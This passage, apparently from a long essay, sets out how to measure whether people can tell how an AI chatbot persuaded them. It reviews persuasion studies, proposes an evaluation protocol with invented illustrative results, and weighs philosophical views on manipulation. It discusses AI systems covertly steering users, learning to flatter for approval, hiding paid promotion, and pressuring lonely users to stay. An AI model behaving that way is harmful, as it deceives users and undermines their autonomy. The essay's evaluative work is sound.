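It is better to ask about one tactic at a time, as in "If the chatbot had given you the same evidence but no compliments, where would you have ended up?" The correct average answer is the average result in the group that received only evidence. If the tactics overlap, people should say they would have ended up in the same place without the flattery and two points lower without the evidence. If the tactics reinforce each other, the correct answers are 10 points lower without the flattery and 12 points lower without the evidence. These answers don't have to add up to 100%, and the question still works if flattery makes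 the chatbot less persuasive.

### What people have told AI researchers

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied what an AI could say and collected people's explanations. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 with the standard version, but by only 3.8 when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. When it was told to inform instead of persuade, it did much less to build rapport, yet belief still fell by 11.6 points.

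Participants then explained in a sentence or two why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Another AI model classified the explanations without being told which version each person had used. Of the people who had talked with the version without evidence, only 5.2% credited facts or logic, compared with 34.5% of the others, and 18.1% complained that the AI lacked evidence, compared with 7.3%. At the group level, the explanations clearly reflected what the AI had done.

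This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. The researchers asked people what had persuaded them only if their belief had fallen, and asked everyone else why they had not been persuaded. Belief probably fell for fewer people in the group without evidence, so fewer of them were asked what had persuaded them. People may also mention facts because they remember reading them, whether or not the facts changed their minds. Some people whose ratings had dropped slightly denied that the AI had persuaded them at all.

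Removing the evidence also led the AI to tell more stories and appeal more to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they removed a bundle of features, so the lost seven points do not cleanly measure what evidence contributed. An experiment on dividing credit would need to check the transcripts for such side effects.

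Other AI studies have collected explanations without being able to check them in this way. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tested training to help people resist AI persuasion, participants gave reasons for their decisions, and two researchers sorted the reasons into practical, personal and AI-related. People gave reasons unrelated to the AI more often than AI-related ones. These reasons can't be checked against the AI's tactics in the same way, because the researchers classified the tactics afterwards instead of assigning them at random. Someone who says she chose a hotel for its rating could be right, or she might have cared about the rating only because the AI kept mentioning it.

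In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the researchers assigned eight strategies at random, such as stirring emotion or making people imagine that they would regret doing nothing. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect. They generally gave the highest ratings to the intended effect of their own AI's strategy, so they could tell something about its tactics. The researchers didn't ask which tactic had persuaded them.

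Ratings like these can also reflect a general impression. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers raising money for Save the Children, people rated the AI higher on all seven persuasive mechanisms in the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If participants instead have to say where they would have ended up without each tactic, they can't simply give every tactic a high rating, and researchers can compare the group's answers with the outcomes of people who never encountered that tactic.

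## Putting the measures together in one study

An evaluator can run the tests described so far on the same people, but the order matters because each question can change the answers to later ones. The protocol below is an illustration with made-up results. It includes a human baseline, which is the attributional accuracy people show after another person persuades them under the same conditions. Without this baseline, a low score for an AI might only reflect how little people usually know about what changed their minds.

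### The three groups

The evaluator recruits 1,200 adults, who rate the rent cap from 0 to 100 along with 20 or so other policies. A week later, chance gives each of them one of three partners for a 15-minute text conversation, with 400 people in each group:

- *persuasive AI*: has instructions to raise support for the cap
- *neutral AI*: has instructions to explain both sides and favour neither
- *human persuader*: makes the same case as the persuasive AI, from the same sheet of checked facts

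The neutral AI also discusses rents, because if it discussed travel, participants could tell the two AIs apart by topic and hardly anyone would give a false alarm. The drawback is that a balanced discussion of rents may also change people's views, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the steering rather than the effect of having a conversation at all.

Human persuaders are harder to organise than AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues kept human persuaders logged in alongside the AI models and assigned participants to one or the other as they arrived, but participants assigned to a human were matched less often because a persuader had to be free. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text from an AI. In two of their studies, people dropped out of AI conversations less often than human ones, so an evaluator should report dropouts for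 each group.

Persuaders given the same facts can still hold very different conversations. In those trials, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. An evaluator should limit the AI in this way to test whether people notice persuasion less when it comes from a machine. This protocol leaves the AI as it is, which is the right choice for testing how well people understand the influence of a product they actually use.

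### The order of the questions

After the conversation, participants go through these steps:

| Step | What participants do | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate the cap again | Any other question might change the rating |
| 2 | Explain their view and describe the conversation in their own words | Nobody has mentioned influence yet, so people who bring it up thought of it themselves |
| 3 | Recall their first rating (a random half) | Later questions hint that their view may have changed |
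| 4 | Say how they would rate the cap now if their partner had explained both sides and favoured neither | This hints that the partner may have favoured a side |
| 5 | Say whether their partner was trying to change their view of the cap, and in which direction | This openly suggests steering |
| 6 | Check a record of their first answers, which is false for some of them (the other half) | People who spot a false record may distrust everything else |
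| 7 | Read the debriefing and ask questions | It gives away the answers to steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | A week later, say who first raised each idea on a list (a random third) | Memory for sources needs time to fade |

Only half of the participants are asked to recall their first rating, because a false record would be too easy to spot right after recalling the real one. Comparing the two halves also shows whether recalling the first rating affects the answers to step 4. People who talked with the neutral AI answer step 4 too. Because they had a balanced discussion, their answer should match their current rating, and any difference comes from the question itself.

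The evaluator randomly selects a third of the participants to take the memory test, because volunteers might be the people who remember the conversation best. The protocol doesn't test whether people correctly identify the argument that persuaded them. Testing that would require several versions of the chatbot with different tactics.

### Scoring the answers about steering

Suppose 30% of people say that the persuasive AI was trying to change their view (the hit rate), and 12% say so of the neutral AI (the false-alarm rate). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas for turning such figures into a measure of sensitivity. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

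d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

On the bell curve used earlier, z is −0.524 for 30% and −1.175 for 12%, so:

d′ for the persuasive AI = −0.524 − (−1.175) = 0.65

If 55% say that the human persuader was trying to change their view, z is 0.126:

d′ for the human persuader = 0.126 − (−1.175) = 1.30

If 12% of the people who notice nothing say yes anyway, then roughly 20% of people noticed the AI's steering and roughly 49% noticed the human's.

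The gap between 30% and 55% is 25 percentage points, but another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to the next:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.034, or 3.4 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here it is 25 ± 6.6 points, or roughly 18 to 32, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

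This calculation treats the 400 answers in each group as independent. If 20 human persuaders hold 20 conversations each, one clumsy persuader could make 20 people suspicious. A correlation of 0.05 between answers from people who had the same persuader would widen the interval to about 17 to 33.

The false-alarm rate is a bigger problem, because it comes from a neutral AI and the protocol has no neutral human. People may be quicker to suspect a human stranger of having an agenda than an AI. If 25% of participants said that a human who gave both sides fairly had an agenda, d′ for the human persuader would be 0.126 − (−0.674) = 0.80, and most of the human's apparent lead over the AI would disappear. A fourth group with neutral human partners would be well worth adding.

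The baseline also applies only to strangers. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, and a woman may see at once that her brother is trying to persuade her.

### Reading the scores together

Accuracy means little without the size of the change in attitude. If an AI persuades nobody and everyone says that it had no effect, they are all correct, but they haven't shown any ability to notice persuasion. Suppose the comparison with the neutral AI and the answers to step 4 give these averages:

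| | Persuasive AI | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect on support for the cap | 12 points | 5 points |
| Effect people report | 6 points | 2 points |
| Effect they leave out | 6 points | 3 points |
| Share they leave out | 50% | 60% |

People recognise a larger share of the AI's influence than of the human's, but the AI still produces twice as much unacknowledged change. The AI would therefore look better than the human if an evaluator published only the share recognised, and worse if she published only the amount unacknowledged. She should publish the actual and reported effects so that readers can work out both measures.

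She should also report the five measures (recall, reported effect, steering, false records and source memory) separately, because they have no common scale. The best score on the recall index is 0, while a higher d′ is better and has no fixed maximum. To average them, she would have to decide how much source memory is worth a given gain in d′, and there is no obvious way to do that.

An average would also hide what needs fixing. A banner stating the AI's purpose might greatly improve the steering score without helping anyone remember whose ideas were whose. The average would rise, although people would be just as likely to take the AI's arguments for their own. (Whether any of these scores should have a pass mark is a question for a later section.)

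### How the study can go wrong

The questions themselves can make people suspicious. To check, the evaluator could give another 100 people the neutral AI and ask them about steering immediately after step 1. If only 5% of them say yes, compared with 12% of those who answered the other questions first, those questions probably made people more suspicious.

Psychologists often end an experiment with a suspicion probe, which asks whether participants thought they were being misled. According to the Association for Psychological Science, researchers have never systematically validated these probes. The probe itself might lead people to infer that there was a trick and then claim they had suspected it. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this and found no sign of it. Some people instead keep quiet about what they know, so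 asking on a screen is safer than asking face to face.

Paid participants may expect deception because they have encountered it in earlier studies. A review by Ortmann and Hertwig (2002) concluded that being deceived in an experiment makes people suspicious. But the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive* describes a study of more than 600 people in which past experience of deception did not predict suspicion. The researchers did not deceive anyone in that study. In this protocol, general suspicion would appear as a high false-alarm rate with the neutral AI. The d′ score partly corrects for it, and comparing newcomers with people who have taken part in many studies would show whether it comes from that experience.

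Another danger is that too few people change their views. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, each effect in the table has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The true effect of the human persuader, measured at 5 points, could then be anywhere from about 2 to 8, and the 2 points that people report could be a quarter of the effect or nearly all of it. The evaluator should decide in advance how large an effect has to be before calculating the share of it that people report.

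Rating the cap twice might also affect the result, for example because people want to seem consistent. Research from 2021 suggested that this matters little, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the conclusion is based on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. The evaluator could check for this effect by having some extra participants skip the first rating, then comparing their later ratings with everyone else's.

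Politeness can distort the answers in two ways. People may not want to accuse a pleasant partner of manipulation, especially a human one, so researchers should tell them that their partner will never see their answers. People may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. The evidence on this second problem is fairly reassuring. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, telling people the researchers' aims did not change the results of studies with over 12,000 participants, and *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports similar findings. But admitting that one has been swayed is more embarrassing than answering most survey questions, so these findings may not apply here.

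*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that researchers who still have doubts can estimate how large they could be. The evaluator could tell some participants that she expects most people to report steering, and others that she expects most not to. If the two groups' answers hardly differ, a wish to please her can't explain much of what participants report.

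Finally, the study's conversations may differ from ordinary use, where people choose the topic, leave when they are bored and rarely give a chatbot an opening to persuade them. Researchers can check for this by comparing the transcripts with ordinary chat logs. If participants write shorter messages, ask fewer questions or stay longer than ordinary users, the scores may not apply to everyday conversations.

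### Deception, consent and debriefing

Radboud University's *Guidelines for Debriefing* distinguish deception from incomplete disclosure, which is common in experiments. Researchers may deceive participants only if the study requires giving them false information about its purpose or procedure, and must debrief them afterwards. Most of this protocol needs only incomplete disclosure. Participants agree to discuss a political issue with a partner who may be a person or an AI, knowing that the researchers will explain part of the study at the end. If a participant asks whether her partner is trying to persuade her, a denial would be a lie, so the AI and the human persuaders should decline to answer.

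The false record in step 6 is deception. It comes after the other questions, so if an ethics committee objects to it, the evaluator can drop it without affecting the rest of that session.

Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* recommends gently asking what participants suspected, explaining any deception gradually and then describing the real purpose of the study. In this study, participants should also see their true first ratings and their partner's instructions, and then be able to withdraw their data.

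The debriefing should also correct any false claims individually. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) found that an enhanced debriefing removed the effect of misinformation when it explicitly named and described that misinformation, and that it gave participants a better experience than a typical debriefing. Participants are unlikely to find the errors themselves. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05).

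An AI may say things that aren't on its sheet of checked facts, so someone has to review the transcripts promptly and send participants corrections. The evaluator should leave the corrected claims out of the memory test, because the corrections will have reminded participants where those claims came from.

It is less clear whether she should try to reverse the change in people's views. If the facts were accurate, participants may reasonably keep their new opinion once they know how they came to it. She should still give them the best arguments against the cap and avoid any issue they are about to vote on.

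The transcripts also need protecting. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 examples but withheld the rest, because transcripts often contain personal data and publishing them with the attitude changes could help people train more persuasive AI.

### Whether simulated users could take part instead

Using AI models to play the participants would be cheaper and would avoid deceiving real people. It might also seem to solve the problem of the missing rating, because a researcher could run the same simulated woman with and without the conversation.

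However, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the simulated woman may not be the same person across conditions. A language model uses the conversation to fill in whatever its description of a person leaves out. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man might become a serious athlete when a health coach speaks technically, and someone less active when the coach speaks in general terms. A simulated woman who hears the case for a rent cap might similarly become a tenant. Lin and colleagues suggest asking about something the conversation couldn't have changed, such as the user's race. If the answers differ between conditions, the researcher is comparing different simulated people.

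Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects either. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in a climate experiment. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple statistical methods did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were about twice as large.

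Models are especially poor substitutes for people in memory tests. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memories mostly made little difference. Making them answer from four short notes brought their scores closer to human ones, though the models didn't always forget the way people do.

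Wu found a similar difference with switched answers. When he told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected, nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, because they could reread their original answer in the conversation. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer contained only the choice, without the reasons. These results depend on what text is in the conversation, so they are weak evidence about whether a person would notice the switch.

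Simulated users also change their minds differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) matched 391 people in the UK with simulated versions of themselves. When given each person's real starting view, five of six models had no consistent bias in one direction. But the models changed position more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. They also couldn't produce realistic starting views on their own. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) asked eight models which replies in an online forum had changed the original poster's mind. The models scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

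Newer simulators may do better in some respects. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged them and 8.2% of replies that agreed with them. One GPT simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases and seemed to react mainly to whether the assistant was right. Another GPT model and two Claude models were much closer to real users in how they responded to being challenged, but they pushed back too often overall.

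The most encouraging result comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), which tracks a simulated person's beliefs with an explicit probability model. An AI judge scored the simulation's behaviour 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, about the same as real people's (80.0) and well above an ordinary language model's (64.7). But its error in reproducing people's belief changes was 0.143, hardly smaller than the ordinary model's 0.145, so it may be better at seeming human than at predicting what people will believe.

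In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) accept simulated participants for exploratory work, but not as substitutes for people in hypothesis tests. They allow one exception, when researchers also collect human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones statistically. This could make some estimates more precise, but the human answers would still have to come from people who had talked with the AI.

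Simulations are more useful for testing the questionnaire before anyone takes it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning to see whether they understand a question as the researcher intended. An evaluator could use this method on step 5 to check whether some people might think "trying to change your view" includes simply giving them information.

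## Whether poor self-knowledge is a harm in itself

Suppose a real study produced the invented results from the last section, in which a persuasive AI raises people's support for the rent cap by 12 points but they report an effect of only six. Suppose also that everything the AI told them was true and that most of them are happy with their new view. Whether the six unreported points count against the AI depends on what, if anything, is wrong with not knowing what changed one's mind.

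Someone who thinks this matters for AI safety could be making any of three claims:

- *Self-knowledge is a value.* People are worse off for not knowing what changed their minds, even if nothing else goes wrong.
- *Poor self-knowledge is a warning sign.* It may do little harm itself, but it is more common when an AI is doing something harmful.
- *Self-knowledge is a necessary condition for safety.* An AI that leaves people unable to explain their changes of mind is unsafe, whatever else is true of it.

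An argument can succeed for one of these and fail for the others.

### Influence that people cannot weigh up

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that online manipulation can cost people money, but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, or control over their own decisions. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains as influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become aware of.

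If the woman in the rent case knows that a tenants' group wrote the chatbot's instructions, she can ask what the group left out, look up the landlords' figures or end the chat. If she doesn't know, she may treat the chatbot as a neutral adviser, and the group's plan will shape her decision without her having a chance to object. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people can't consent to an influence they are unaware of, and may fail to resist one they don't want.

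Not everyone accepts that hidden influence reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators usually leave the choice to their target. She also thinks an autonomous person wouldn't want to avoid all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. It concludes that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume that it does.

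One answer to Buss is that autonomy includes being able to achieve one's own goals, which false beliefs make harder. This answer works well when a chatbot misleads people, but less well when it gives the woman accurate figures and hides only who is paying for it, because she ends up better informed than before. If the chatbot wrongs her, it does so by keeping her from judging its advice as that of an interested party.

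What the chatbot hides also matters. Carroll and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it is operating. They add that it is unclear which of these kinds of ignorance should count. Some philosophers think manipulators hide their intentions. Radim Belohrad, for example, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones.

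All these views depend on what the woman knows while she is making up her mind. Suppose she knows throughout the chat that the chatbot is arguing for the cap, allows for that and agrees with it anyway. A month later she has forgotten the conversation and thinks she always supported the cap. She would fail the tests of recall and source memory, but nobody hid anything from her when she decided. If she instead worked out that the chatbot was steering her only after she had signed a petition, she would pass a later test, but the knowledge would have come too late to protect her. The argument from autonomy therefore gives us much more reason to test whether people notice steering as it happens than whether they remember it later.

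### Beliefs that outlast their sources

Remembering a source also matters for a more practical reason, because it lets people reconsider a claim when they learn that its source is unreliable. Suppose a chatbot convinced the woman that rent caps cut evictions by a third, and a month later she hears that this chatbot gives made-up figures. She can check the claim or drop it if she remembers where she got it, but if she thinks she read it in a newspaper, hearing this won't affect her belief.

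The computer scientist Jon Doyle wrote a program in 1979 that shows exactly what she has lost. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes how the program stores beliefs together with the reasons for them. Each reason has three parts:

(I, O, c)

Here c is the belief that the reason supports, I lists the beliefs that must be present for the reason to work, and O lists the beliefs that must be absent. The woman's reason would look like this:

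| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| I | The chatbot said that rent caps cut evictions by a third |
| O | The chatbot makes up figures |
| c | Rent caps cut evictions by a third |

Once the program adds the belief that the chatbot makes up figures, this reason is no longer valid, and the program drops c unless another reason supports it. If the program had stored c with both lists empty, c would be a basic premise, and the program would keep it despite the news about the chatbot. Someone who has forgotten her source is in the same position. If she has misattributed the claim, I and O refer to the newspaper rather than the chatbot. She will keep the claim when she should drop it, and might drop it for no good reason if she stops trusting the newspaper.

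Knowing the source of a belief isn't always enough to correct it, however. Greenspan and Loftus point out that inadmissible evidence still affects jurors' verdicts after they have been told to disregard it. Some corrections also work without knowledge of the source. A headline saying that rent caps do not cut evictions by a third would correct the woman's belief wherever she thought she had got it. She needs to know the source when the news is only about the source, for example if a report reveals that a company has been telling its chatbot to favour certain clients but doesn't list the claims affected. Unlike a conversation at a party, her old chats can be searched, but she would do this only if it occurred to her that the belief might have come from the chatbot.

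People have a practical interest in knowing their sources, especially when a source is likely to be unreliable or the claim is hard to check.

### Why forgetting is often rational

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people who stored the evidence for all their beliefs would fill their minds with clutter. He favoured a coherence theory, on which people may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs. Doyle writes that "pedigrees do not matter" on such a theory. If the woman's support for the cap fits with everything else she knows about housing, she doesn't have to remember how it began.

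This is harder to say when the belief was formed irrationally. In *Forget and Forgive*, Dogramaci imagines Joe, a coffee addict who comes to believe that coffee is healthy purely because he wants it to be, and then forgets how he came to believe it. Either forgetting alone has made Joe's belief rational, or the belief is still irrational and nothing he knows gives him a reason to change it. Philosophers disagree about the case, and Dogramaci observes that many rely on intuition alone.

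Dogramaci sides with Joe. Very roughly, he argues that we criticise irrational beliefs to make people more trustworthy when they tell us things, and that criticising Joe now can't achieve this because he has forgotten what he did wrong. The same argument would excuse a woman who has forgotten that a chatbot's flattery persuaded her, but not the chatbot's developer, who can still respond to criticism by changing the product. The puzzle about forgotten evidence is about whether the believer is at fault, whereas an evaluator wants to know whether the AI is.

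Forgetting can also make an unjustified initial belief harder to correct. Dogramaci gives the example of someone who is too confident that a coin is biased. Suppose a biased coin would land heads 75% of the time, and two people watch a coin land heads 10 times and tails 10 times. One began with a reasonable 50% confidence that it was biased, and the other with an unjustified 90%. If both reason perfectly from what they see, the first ends at about 5% and the second at about 34%. The second person can fully correct the error only by learning that the original 90% was unjustified. Similarly, if a chatbot influenced someone's belief without justification, the effect could persist even if she responded sensibly to all the evidence she saw afterwards.

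In debriefing experiments, researchers give people false evidence and later tell them it was false, but some people go on believing what it suggested. Harman's theory seems to imply that this is rational. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that it is not, even on a coherence theory, because these people now have a positive reason to think their grounds were bad. But someone who has forgotten her source may not realise that a correction applies to her own belief, and can then rationally keep a false belief. So showing that it is rational to forget sources doesn't show that it is harmless.

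### The comparison with ordinary influence

People also fail to notice how other people influence them, as the students in the busing experiment did, so it may seem unfair to hold an AI to a higher standard than a classmate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about "nudges", which are small changes to how options are presented, such as putting healthy food at eye level. Defenders say that something has to be at eye level, so choosing what goes there can't be manipulative. The entry gives a counterexample in which passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. His bump isn't excused by the fact that the others were unavoidable. Likewise, a company isn't entitled to design influences that people won't notice just because people will always miss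 some.

That reply works only for deliberate influence. Carroll and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A system might copy manipulative writing in its training data, or learn that flattery wins users' approval. Some philosophers would say that such a system doesn't really manipulate anyone. Others would call it manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent this. The second view seems more useful for safety, since people can be at fault for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they didn't intend it.

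The human baseline also can't show how much misunderstanding is acceptable, though the objection assumes it can. A single AI system can push millions of people in the same direction, whereas the unnoticed influences of friends and relatives are more likely to push in different directions and partly cancel out.

### What people gain from a wrong explanation

In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argues that everyday confabulation has benefits as well as costs. People who confabulate usually know their own attitudes and are wrong only about what caused them. Giving a reason helps them see themselves as competent and consistent, which helps them persist with their goals. She cites research in which graduates looking for work were more likely to get desirable job offers if they played down how much their preferences had changed. Sharing a reason also lets other people question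 it, which is harder to do when someone just says "I don't know".

Bortolotti thinks the main harm is that a wrong explanation often brings other unfounded beliefs with it. Someone who says she chose one of several identical pairs of stockings because it was the brightest has a false belief about the stockings. But if she chooses a nightgown because of its position and says she chose it for its softness, and it is the softest, she is wrong only about herself. In the rent case, if the sheer number of claims moved the woman and she credits the accurate eviction figures, she has no false belief about housing. If she credits a newspaper that never printed them, she may also trust that newspaper more than she should.

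However, these benefits give an AI company little excuse for withholding information from users. *Stranger than Fiction* is about people who can't access the information they would need to give accurate explanations. A company that has told its chatbot to promote something has much of that information and could share it. Bortolotti suspects that accurate explanations wouldn't support people's confidence as well as the ones they invent. That might be a reason to let users decline an explanation, but not to withhold it from those who want one.

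### Manipulation that everyone can see

Much of what people ordinarily call manipulation isn't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone makes no secret of what he wants. In a 2025 book, the philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, through either trickery or pressure. Trickery, which usually needs some concealment, gives them a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, and it can be applied openly.

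Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that open pressure isn't manipulation. If the parents can't resist the nagging, the teenager has coerced them, and if they can but give in, they have simply acted on a bad reason. Carroll and colleagues similarly say that an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't.

This may be right about the word "manipulation", but open pressure can still harm users who have excellent self-knowledge. A companion chatbot that begged a lonely user not to log off could do real harm even if the user understood exactly what it was doing.

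That doesn't settle whether self-knowledge is necessary for safety, because it could be necessary without being sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, we need an example of a safe AI whose users don't know what changed their minds.

### Three cases

Misattributing an idea learned from an honest tutor is probably harmless. A girl asks an AI tutor for help with geometry, and it shows her why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Two years later, she can still prove it but misattributes the idea to herself, and she may not remember that it once puzzled her. Yet she agreed to the teaching, what she learned is true, and she can check it without the tutor. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example to show that not all intentional influence is manipulative. They note that a system for teaching maths would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and that people can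 meaningfully consent to this.

The case is less clear if the tutor teaches her something she can't check for herself, such as the safe dose of a medicine. If its medical lessons later turn out to contain errors, she would need to know which of her beliefs came from it. The danger would come from the errors themselves, though forgetting where she learned them would make them harder to correct.

Suppose a shopping assistant describes every book accurately but praises some more warmly because a publisher is paying, and hides this from the customer. She thinks it is only trying to find a book she will like. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective that is hidden from them. The shopping assistant fits this definition, but the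 tutor doesn't because it never hid its aim.

In the third case, a chatbot announces that it works for a landlords' association and wants people to oppose the rent cap. It then quotes a study in which rents rose after a city introduced a cap, without mentioning that they rose faster in neighbouring cities. A man's support for the cap falls from 60 to 30. He remembers that he started at 60, knows that the chatbot was trying to change his mind and correctly names the study as the reason. He could get full marks on every test of self-knowledge, but he has been misled about what rent caps do.

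The table compares how the three cases fare under self-knowledge and three rival criteria.

| Criterion | Honest tutor | Shopping assistant | Partisan chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know what changed their minds | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The resulting beliefs are true | Passes | May pass | Fails |
| The methods are honest | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| People endorse the influence once told | Probably passes | Varies between people | Depends on what they learn |

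Judging the three cases by self-knowledge gives the wrong result in two of them, because it would fault the tutor, which did nothing wrong, and clear the chatbot that misleads. Judging them by whether the methods were honest gives the right result in all three. However, I chose the cases to separate the criteria, and the honesty criterion has its own difficulties.

### Rival criteria

Truth would be the simplest criterion if evaluators could apply it. They can check whether rent caps cut evictions by a third, but whether a person should support a rent cap also depends on her values. True statements can also mislead. Carroll and colleagues observe that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. And a person can reach a true belief by luck. If she supports the cap because a chatbot flattered her, she might have opposed it just as firmly had a chatbot arguing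 against it flattered her instead.

An evaluator might look at harm instead. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires the same unobserved comparison as a claim about what changed her mind, and it raises the same question of what "without it" means. If the comparison is with her view before the conversation, every change might count as a harm, including learning the news. If it is with how her view would have developed without the AI, someone still has to judge which outcome is better for her, and people who disagree about politics will disagree about that.

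Judging an AI by the honesty of its methods avoids some of these problems, since an evaluator can read its instructions and transcripts without deciding whether people ought to support a rent cap. But she needs a standard of honesty that covers more than factual accuracy. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, which fits the partisan chatbot's use of the study. Michael Klenk says manipulators disregard whether their methods reveal real reasons to the other person. His account suits AI because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. A chatbot that used whatever phrasing worked best, regardless of whether it gave people good reasons, would be manipulative on his account even if it said nothing false.

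The hard cases involve emotion and emphasis. A graphic picture of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, but many people wouldn't call it manipulative. An AI can tell someone 37 accurate things in 15 minutes and persuade her mainly by their number. Each claim is honest, but the overall presentation may not be, because she may take the length of the list as a sign that there is little to say for the other side.

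Endorsement leaves the judgement to the person affected. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them (for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month) and afterwards whether they approve of how they changed. Most people in the book experiment kept their book after learning about the promotion, so the shopping assistant might do fairly well on this criterion.

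But the influence may itself produce people's approval. Whether someone has come to support or oppose the rent cap, she will probably be glad of her new view. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether we can compare the judgements of a person's earlier and later selves. Companies also have a conflict of interest when they ask users whether they approve, because they may not want to hear that users would rather spend less time with their product. An evaluator could reduce the first problem by describing the AI's methods to people who haven't yet talked with it and asking whether they would accept those methods.

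People's answers also depend on what they learn beforehand. The man who talked with the partisan chatbot already knows who runs it and might say he is happy to have been persuaded, but he probably wouldn't be if he learned about the neighbouring cities. An evaluator therefore has to tell people about any misleading claims the AI made as well as its purpose.

Endorsement is also linked to self-knowledge, because a woman who believes the chatbot had no effect on her will say there is nothing to endorse. Before asking for her approval, the evaluator would have to show her the two ratings and the control group's results. She doesn't need to have noticed the influence herself, but she needs to accept that it happened before her approval means much.

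### How much a low score should count

If self-knowledge is valuable in itself, a low score is always bad in one respect, but other things can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. This seems justified, but an honest way of stopping her would have been better. The same might be true of a chatbot that covertly steered people away from danger.

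Some philosophers doubt that hidden influence is bad even in this limited sense. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, the shopping assistant might wrong its customers by infringing a right not to be deceived about whom it works for, and their poor self-knowledge would only be a result of that wrong. Her critics question whether every clear case of wrongful manipulation infringes an independent right. The tutor example suggests that self-knowledge, if it has value, matters more in some cases than in others. The girl loses almost nothing by forgetting who taught her geometry, whereas the customer could have used the knowledge she lacked to judge how far to trust the recommendation.

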